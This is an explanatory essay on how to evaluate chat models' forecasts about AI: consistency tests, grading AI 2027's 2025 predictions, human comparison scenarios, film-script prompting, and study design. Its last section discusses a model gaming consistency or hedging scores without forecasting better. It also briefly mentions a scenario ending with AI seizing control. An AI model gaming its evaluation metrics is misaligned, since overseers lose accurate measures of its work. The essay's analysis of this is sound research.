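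The study compared only a small group of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets. The ten consistency tests combined had only slightly higher correlations on the betting metric, 0.62 and 0.49, but reached 0.85 and 0.66 on a second metric based on statistical noise.

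The models are now old, but the method suits long-range forecasts. The researchers released 3,000 tests on questions that resolve by 2028. More recently, Dai and colleagues found that variation across repeated answers helped predict the size of a model's errors, which also supports measuring that variation.

A model can be consistent and still be far too hopeful. The Skew score in *OptimismBench* is essentially a negation test, which checks consistency, so it can't identify optimism. Consistency tests also need probabilities, so a researcher would have to ask the model for them separately when testing an essay like Passage A.

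### Grading the claims that come due first

A long scenario usually makes some claims about the next few months, which people can grade while the rest is still open. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The following February, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of its authors, graded its claims about 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

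In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described the difficulty of judging such a text. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks working out a future in detail is valuable even if a particular hypothesis is unlikely. A grader who counts every missed detail as a failed prediction would therefore treat the authors as more confident than they were.

For claims with numbers, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. As a rough illustration, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and had reached $500 billion by October, about six months later. The same rise took about two months in the scenario, so a simple ratio of the times gives a pace of about a third.

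They graded the rest of the story passage by passage in words. These examples, which mix both kinds, show where judgement comes in:

| Claim in *AI 2027* | What the graders found | What they had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Very little |
| Coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams | More autonomous agents, but no especially large use in those apps | Whether being right in spirit is enough |
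| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of the others | A lead of perhaps 0 to 2 months | How to measure a lead |
| No more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | The "MechaHitler" posts by xAI's chatbot Grok | Whether an incident counts if users partly prompted it |

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* graded some passages as correct but easy, because what they described was already true when the scenario came out. Other passages couldn't be graded. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, a reader pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes badly wrong.

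#### One scenario, several grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging within categories first gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They favored the category averages because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want that subject to dominate. This choice is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they had published the weights along with the scenario.

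The choice of baseline matters even more for the length of coding task that a model can complete 80% of the time, as estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 forecasting model, which makes the forecast almost exactly right. But progress was only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error, and by that baseline the forecast was much too fast.

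A second grading, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It left out the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the disappointing ones, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up. The authors also wondered whether their largest error, on how much the public cares about AI, came partly from choosing the wrong survey question.

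Writing predictions so that they can be graded helps less than one might expect. *Predictions* (2026), from the yearly State of AI Report, gives each prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The forecasters graded their ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, three misses and five "partials". The success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The forecasters advise readers to be suspicious of partials, since they grade their own predictions.

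For a model-written scenario, two coders could use the earlier coding procedure to list the claims due within a year, then fix the baselines and weights before any of the claims resolve. They should drop claims that were already true on the day the model wrote the text. People who don't know which model wrote it should then grade the claims. It would also help to list the conditions that would change each grade, as *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum for Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI forecasts, does.

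A forecast can be accurate about its first year and wrong about later ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when such AI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about it, and grading their predicted scores can't show which of them is right.

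### Finding human texts to compare with

A hopeful ending or a low hedge rate may come from the type of text rather than from the model. Comparing the forecasts with human texts of similar length, date and purpose can help separate the two. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a promising source for this comparison. It presents five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a runaway take-off, each with a list of assumptions and two alternative endings.

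The paired endings are useful for testing a tone measure because they follow the same main story. In one ending to the plateau scenario, AI becomes a cheap and ordinary tool that most people have time to get used to. In the other, criminals exploit freely available models and the public loses trust in digital life. A good tone measure should score the first ending higher.

The take-off scenario is harder. In its dark ending, AI systems seize control of the world and leave a shrinking human population in protected zones, where people live comfortably and in flawless health under a "benevolent dictatorship". This ending could easily score as optimistic on a word list. The brighter ending includes abundance and double-digit economic growth, but people also withdraw from politics and AIs no longer act only in human interests. Raters could score both endings first, to show how large a gap the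 automatic measures should produce.

These scenarios can't show how often human forecasters choose hopeful endings, because every scenario has two endings by design. The share of hopeful endings therefore doesn't reflect what the authors expect. Their stated purpose is to help policymakers test plans against a range of futures. A fair comparison would require either asking models for two endings as well or using human texts whose authors were free to choose the ending.

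Hedge rates raise a similar problem. The stories are mostly in the present tense ("AI stocks nosedive"), while the caution is in the introduction and the lists of assumptions. Counting hedges only in the stories would overstate the authors' confidence in events they present as possibilities. An ordinary essay by a chat model would seem less confident by comparison, even if it expressed the same uncertainty.

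The scenarios begin in mid-2025. If a model's training data runs later than that, it covers how the first part turned out and may include the scenarios themselves. Newly commissioned human forecasts on the same questions, with the same word limit, would avoid both problems but would cost more.

### Does fiction make forecasts worse?

Genre may affect accuracy as well as style. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compares a direct prompt with a fictional one, using 12 models and 334 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models also received summaries of relevant news. In the direct version, the model had to reason like an expert forecaster and give a probability. In the fictional version, it wrote a film script set after the event, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock say what probability their models had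 given.

Each model answered each question five times. These Brier scores use the median of the five answers:

| Model | Direct question | Film script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script, and the other, Qwen3-235B, improved only very slightly. With the script, DeepSeek-v3 did worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would score by always answering 50%. On another 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news on the day each question opened, ten of the 12 models did worse with the script.

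The result is hard to attribute to chance, but the fictional framing may not explain it. The direct prompt included instructions to look for similar past events, weigh the arguments on both sides and check the answer. The script had to be under 150 words, which left little room for these steps. The script prompt also described the forecasters' models as "NEVER wrong", which could lead a model to give extreme probabilities. But the two Claude models instead gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

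A cleaner experiment would vary genre and room for reasoning separately by prompting for a long essay, a short essay, a long story and a short story, all with the same instructions about accuracy. If the stories did worse at both lengths, fiction would be the likely cause. Until someone runs that experiment, researchers shouldn't average essays and stories together or assume that a finding about one holds for the other.

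### A study that could test the suspicion

These checks could fit into one study of how chat models write about the future of AI. A researcher could pick 40 questions, some about AI and some about other subjects, and write three wordings of each. One wording might be "What will happen to office work by 2030?", and another might include a request for a forecast that someone could check later. The researcher would collect ten answers to each wording from each of four models, for a total of 4,800 texts. Human writers would answer the same questions under the same word limits.

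Each prompt needs several wordings because a model may hedge in response to one phrase. Repeated samples show whether a hopeful ending is typical of the model or occurred by chance. But extra wordings and samples don't add new questions, which affects the statistics.

Each model in this study writes 30 texts per question. If a text has 20 sentences, that makes 24,000 sentences per model, but sentences about the same question resemble each other. A standard formula estimates how many independent sentences they are worth:

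Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of sentences, m is the number per question, and r, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how similar sentences about the same question are. With r at 0.1, the 24,000 sentences give only as much information as about 394 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would make the margin of error nearly eight times too small, so trivial differences would look significant.

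The simplest solution is to average each model's scores for each question and compare the models on those 40 averages. A difference between two models is convincing if it appears across most of the questions. Adding questions would narrow the margin of error more than collecting more essays on the existing ones.

Raters shouldn't know who or what wrote a text. Chat models often use headings and bullet points in recognisable ways, so the researcher needs to give all the texts the same layout as well as remove names. The researcher can also ask raters to guess whether a person or a model wrote each text. If most guesses are right, the raters weren't blind, and their expectations about chatbots may have affected the scores.

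At least two people should rate each text in a sample, and the researcher should report their agreement separately for each measure, because a single kappa for all the measures would hide differences between them. For example, raters might agree well on whether an ending is hopeful but poorly on whether the evidence supports it.

The researcher should also include some controlled edits and placebo edits in the sample without telling the raters. They should publish the word lists, judge prompts and main comparisons before generating the texts, because with this many possible scores, someone who chooses the comparison afterwards can almost always find one that makes models' forecasts look too hedged or too optimistic.

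### When a score becomes a training target

A model trained to hedge less, commit more and give probabilities could turn Passage A's first sentence into "AI agents will transform office work by 2030 (72%)". This removes the hedge and adds a number, but nobody can score the forecast without a definition of "transform", and the 72% may not be based on anything.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* reports the nearest experiment on forecasts, though it involved no training. A system asked GPT-4o mini a question and some logically related ones, adjusted the answers until they were logically consistent, and returned the adjusted probability. The system could also repeat this process up to four times. It became more consistent on the tests it was adjusting for, especially negation, but it did not reliably improve on the other tests or forecast more accurately.

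Making a forecaster more consistent didn't make it more accurate, even though consistency and accuracy had been strongly correlated across models. The researchers warn that a model trained on their consistency scores could likewise learn to improve those scores without forecasting better. They suggest having an adversary keep inventing new tests that the model is likely to fail.

Results described earlier suggest the same. Prediction cards increased commitment without a confirmed gain in accuracy. Faithful uncertainty tuning, which unlike the cards involved training, improved a model's hedges but not its answers, which it was not meant to improve. Searches found no study that trained a model on its hedge rate or its number of resolvable claims and then checked its forecasts.

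The Brier score is much harder to exploit. If a model believes that an event has probability q and states p, the score it should expect is

Expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A model's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is lowest only when the model states the probability it actually estimates. If its estimate is 60%, its expected score is 0.24 when it states 60% and about 0.36 when it states 95% to sound decisive. A penalty for hedging doesn't discourage this overstatement, because the 95% version would earn the same reward or a better one.

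A Brier score can't be computed until a question resolves, so a developer can train only on questions that resolve soon, and skill on those may not carry over to forecasts about 2035. If the developer also rewards clear wording, it should keep a set of resolved questions and a few wording measures out of training. If the model hedges less after training but has the same Brier score on those questions, only its style has changed.
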